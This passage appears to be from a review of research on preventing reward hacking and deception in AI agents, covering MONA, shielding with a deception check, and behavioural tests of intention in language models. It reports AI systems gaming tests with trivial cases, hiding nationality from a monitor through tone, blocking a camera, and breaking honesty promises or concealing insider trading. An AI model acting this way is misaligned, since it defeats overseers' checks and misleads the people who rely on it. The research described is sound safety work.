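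Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write trivial tests and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

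In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summary. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality.

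This may not be deception of the monitor, although it looks like it. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. In that run, at least, the model had nothing to gain by evading the monitor, so hiding the nationality would not meet the intention condition for deception.

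In the third environment, an agent on a small grid earns reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from data the MONA researchers released, that an ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of cases. The MONA agent never did this, and it completed the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

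These results depend on how the overseer sets the approval score. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen copy, and nationality was again hidden in them. Approval therefore has to reflect how good an action looks in advance, not how it turns out. Even then, MONA doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacks, since the first step of one may look good in its own right.

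The MONA agent in the camera game had a perfect source of approval, calculated from the intended behaviour. Heath replaced this source with simple classifiers that learned to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking. The best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each configuration once. The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at what it tries may not be capable of blocking a camera.

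## Shielding: rejecting policies that fail a deception check

An adviser trained on a path-specific objective has no incentive to learn to advise. Shielding leaves the agent's objective unchanged and restricts its actions instead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield in advance from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace the action only if it is unsafe. Either way, the shield has to look ahead. For example, to keep a car from going over a cliff, it must make the car brake while there is still room to stop.

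Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use shields that account for chance. They define an action's risk as the probability that the agent will break the safety rule if it takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. The shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold and can substitute a fallback, such as braking. They report that reinforcement-learning researchers have made little use of shields, partly because building the model of the environment takes expertise.

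### The deception check

Sahbane and colleagues shield S's whole policy, because a single action doesn't reveal deception. Defending is honest when S is strong, and the test for intention compares one policy with another. Their algorithm needs the game, T's policy, a proposition φ and a reference policy for S that the developer knows to be safe. It then repeats these steps:

1. S plays a round using the reference policy.
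2. The algorithm calculates S's optimal policy.
3. The deception check compares this candidate with the reference policy.
4. If the candidate passes, it becomes the new reference policy. If it fails, S keeps the old one.

The check goes through every possible setting of the game. In each one, it computes whether S intends to cause T's decision, whether each agent believes φ, and whether φ is true. It rejects the candidate policy as soon as it finds a setting that meets the definition of deception.

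A setting and the agents' policies together determine every variable, so these questions have definite answers. The check is sound because it rejects a policy only after finding a setting in which S deceives T. It is complete because it tries every setting, so it finds any case in which S deceives T. Both properties hold only for the game, reference policy and proposition that the developer supplies.

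In the war game, if the honest policy is the reference, the check rejects always defending, because S would deceive T when weak.

### The betting game

In the betting game that Sahbane and colleagues built, a number X is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and Y is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. S sees both and reports a value for X. T sees only the report and bets on X. S gains when T bets correctly, but when Y is 1, S gains more if T bets on the number after X (0 follows 2).

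The paper gives no exact payoffs for S. For illustration, suppose that S gets 1 when T bets correctly, and gets 2 when Y is 1 and T bets on the next number up. T gets 1 for a correct bet.

| S's policy | S's expected return | T's expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Always report X | 1 | 1 |
| Report the next number up when Y is 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 | 0.9 |
| No influence on T | 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × (1 + 2)/3 = 0.4 | 1/3 |

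T's best policy is to trust the report, even if T knows that S sometimes lies. When a lying S reports 1, X is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Betting on the report therefore wins nine times in ten, compared with one time in three if T ignores it. Betting on the number below the report would be better only if Y were 1 more than half the time.

Suppose X is 0 and Y is 1, so under the lying policy S reports 1 and T bets on 1. T falsely believes that X is 1. S does not believe this, since it would have reported 2 if X had been 1. If T were guaranteed to make the same wrong bets whenever Y is 1, S would also earn 1.1 with the honest policy. S therefore intends those bets, and the check rejects the lying policy.

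Sahbane and colleagues trained S in both games with each method and with neither.

| Training | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | Deceptive, optimal return | Deceptive, optimal return |
| Path-specific objective | Not deceptive, best honest return | Not deceptive, suboptimal return |
| Shielding | Not deceptive, best honest return | Not deceptive, best honest return |

Shielding does better in the betting game because it lets S influence T and rules out only the policies that do so by deception.

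### What the guarantee depends on

The developer needs a safe policy to start from, and a policy that avoids deception may still be a poor starting point. In the war game, an S that always retreats never makes T believe that it is strong, so it is safe by the definition. T always attacks, so S earns only 0.1. Relative to always retreating, an S that always defends does not intend to prevent an attack, so the shield would adopt always defending even though it is a bluff.

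The developer must also name φ in advance. Suppose the check in the betting game covers only the proposition "X is 1". A policy could lie only when Y is 1 and X is 1 or 2. Its lies make T believe that X is 2 or 0, so it passes, and it earns S about 1.07, more than honesty does. Checking all three values of X solves the problem here, but nobody could list everything that a chatbot might mislead its users about.

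The algorithm holds T's policy fixed. Sahbane and colleagues justify this by noting that S can rarely gain from lying in these games, so T does best to keep trusting it. A person who had caught S lying might stop trusting it, and the algorithm would have to repeat the check for a target who reacts differently. Both games also last only one step.

An exhaustive check is feasible only in small games. The betting game has six combinations of X and Y, but a game with 30 random yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion settings. Sahbane and colleagues suggest checking a random sample in larger games, but this could easily miss rare lies. If a policy deceives T in one setting in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 equally likely settings will miss the deception 37 per cent of the time. Rare lies are also the kind that benefit the liar in both games, because T keeps trusting a signal that is usually right.

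Finally, nobody has proved that the algorithm finds a good policy. It proposes only the optimal policy, and if that is deceptive, it doesn't direct the search toward the best non-deceptive one. S then keeps its reference policy, even if that policy is poor.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

These games specify S's payoffs and both agents' policies, so the check can use them directly. A developer who wanted to shield a language model would have to infer its beliefs and intentions. Ward and colleagues propose a test for intention that requires only changing the agent's environment and observing what it does. The observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller set of guaranteed outcomes would have produced a change, the agent behaviourally intended the outcome.

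Ward et al. prove that this is equivalent to subjective intention, which compares expected utilities using the agent's own model of the world, if the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning that it maximizes its expected utility after every such change to its environment. It must also prefer its policy π to an alternative π′ only when π is strictly better.

The proof relies on the fact that guaranteeing the outcomes π would have produced anyway leaves π's utility unchanged. If an optimal agent switches to π′ under this guarantee, π′ must be at least as good as π, which is what subjective intention requires. Conversely, an optimal agent will switch if the guarantee makes π′ better than π, and the second condition ensures that it also switches if they are tied.

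Ward and colleagues apply the test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of one agent, it still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in various places did change course.

In 2024 they also tried the test on the language model GPT-4 by writing the guaranteed outcome into the prompt. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests it had intended the user to get help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple".

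A third case was ambiguous. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, in which case it had no such intention. They also suggest that it may have understood the instructions all along, and that the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case the intention may have been real.

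The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. A control prompt could have separated the two effects by mentioning C-4 without saying that the user knew how to make it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticize research on AI scheming for often lacking such controls and relying on anecdotes. They compare it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, which lost credibility when one researcher reviewed his recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously cueing the signs.

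### Motives and beliefs in newer models

We can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we know roughly what it wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals of language models. Prompts can also change a model's beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini maintained this so firmly that they thought it had probably come to believe it, which would make its false statements about its identity sincere.

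Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoid relying on the prompt, partly because models sometimes recognize such prompts as tests. They train two copies of a model on invented documents that make opposite claims about what its grader rewards, then compare how the copies behave. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In 87 per cent of cases, a late version broke a promise of honesty to finish a task when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, compared with 9 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so in 40 and 24 per cent of cases, respectively. This is strong evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward. But the method works only if the documents change the model's beliefs, and Smith and colleagues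 note that such training does not always succeed, especially with implausible claims.

Shkolnikov had two open-weight models play a trader who had acted on inside information, and varied whether the manager asking about it already knew. When she did not know, the preference for concealing the information was 33 percentage points higher in one model and 13 points higher in the other. The chance to mislead her seems to have been part of the reason, since a reflex to deny wrongdoing would not explain the difference. The size of the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. In an exploratory comparison, telling the models to maximize returns made them conceal more even when concealment would lose money. A developer therefore cannot assume that the goal in a prompt is the utility that the deception check needs.

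Beliefs may be easier to infer from behaviour, at least when a model has no reason to hide them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 prompts about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a patient had kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For each case, they used some of the answers to estimate the model's degree of belief as a single number, then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent.

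Even so, a model may fail to act on information it has. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which a model moving through a grid correctly reported a wall in its way and then walked into it. If the model would have made the same move with no wall there, the behavioural definition implies that it did not believe the wall was there. It seems more natural to say that it knew about the wall and failed to use that knowledge.

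Looking inside the model might settle such cases. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on models' internal activations and tested it on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one of them was lying. The classifier distinguished them almost perfectly, which nobody could have done from the denials alone.

But researchers need examples of lies to build or test such a classifier, and to label a statement as a lie they must already know what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, call this circular. They examined seven families of models trained to lie and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Hollinsworth and colleagues' labels also rest on the assumption that training had given one model the goal and an awareness of it.

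Ward and colleagues consider it a major advantage that their test needs no access to a model's internals. It also needs no labelled lies. Because the test measures how behaviour changes across situations, it can help identify which of two models is lying even when their denials are identical. A model with a hidden goal should behave differently when it has a chance to pursue that goal. However, the test requires changes to the environment that are convincing to the model and alter nothing else important, and the C-4 example shows that such changes are hard to arrange.

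Shielding makes mistakes in a deception check more serious because it keeps searching for policies that pass. If the check misses 1 per cent of deceptive policies and its errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 deceptive candidates will pass. The shield then uses that policy as the reference for checking the next one.
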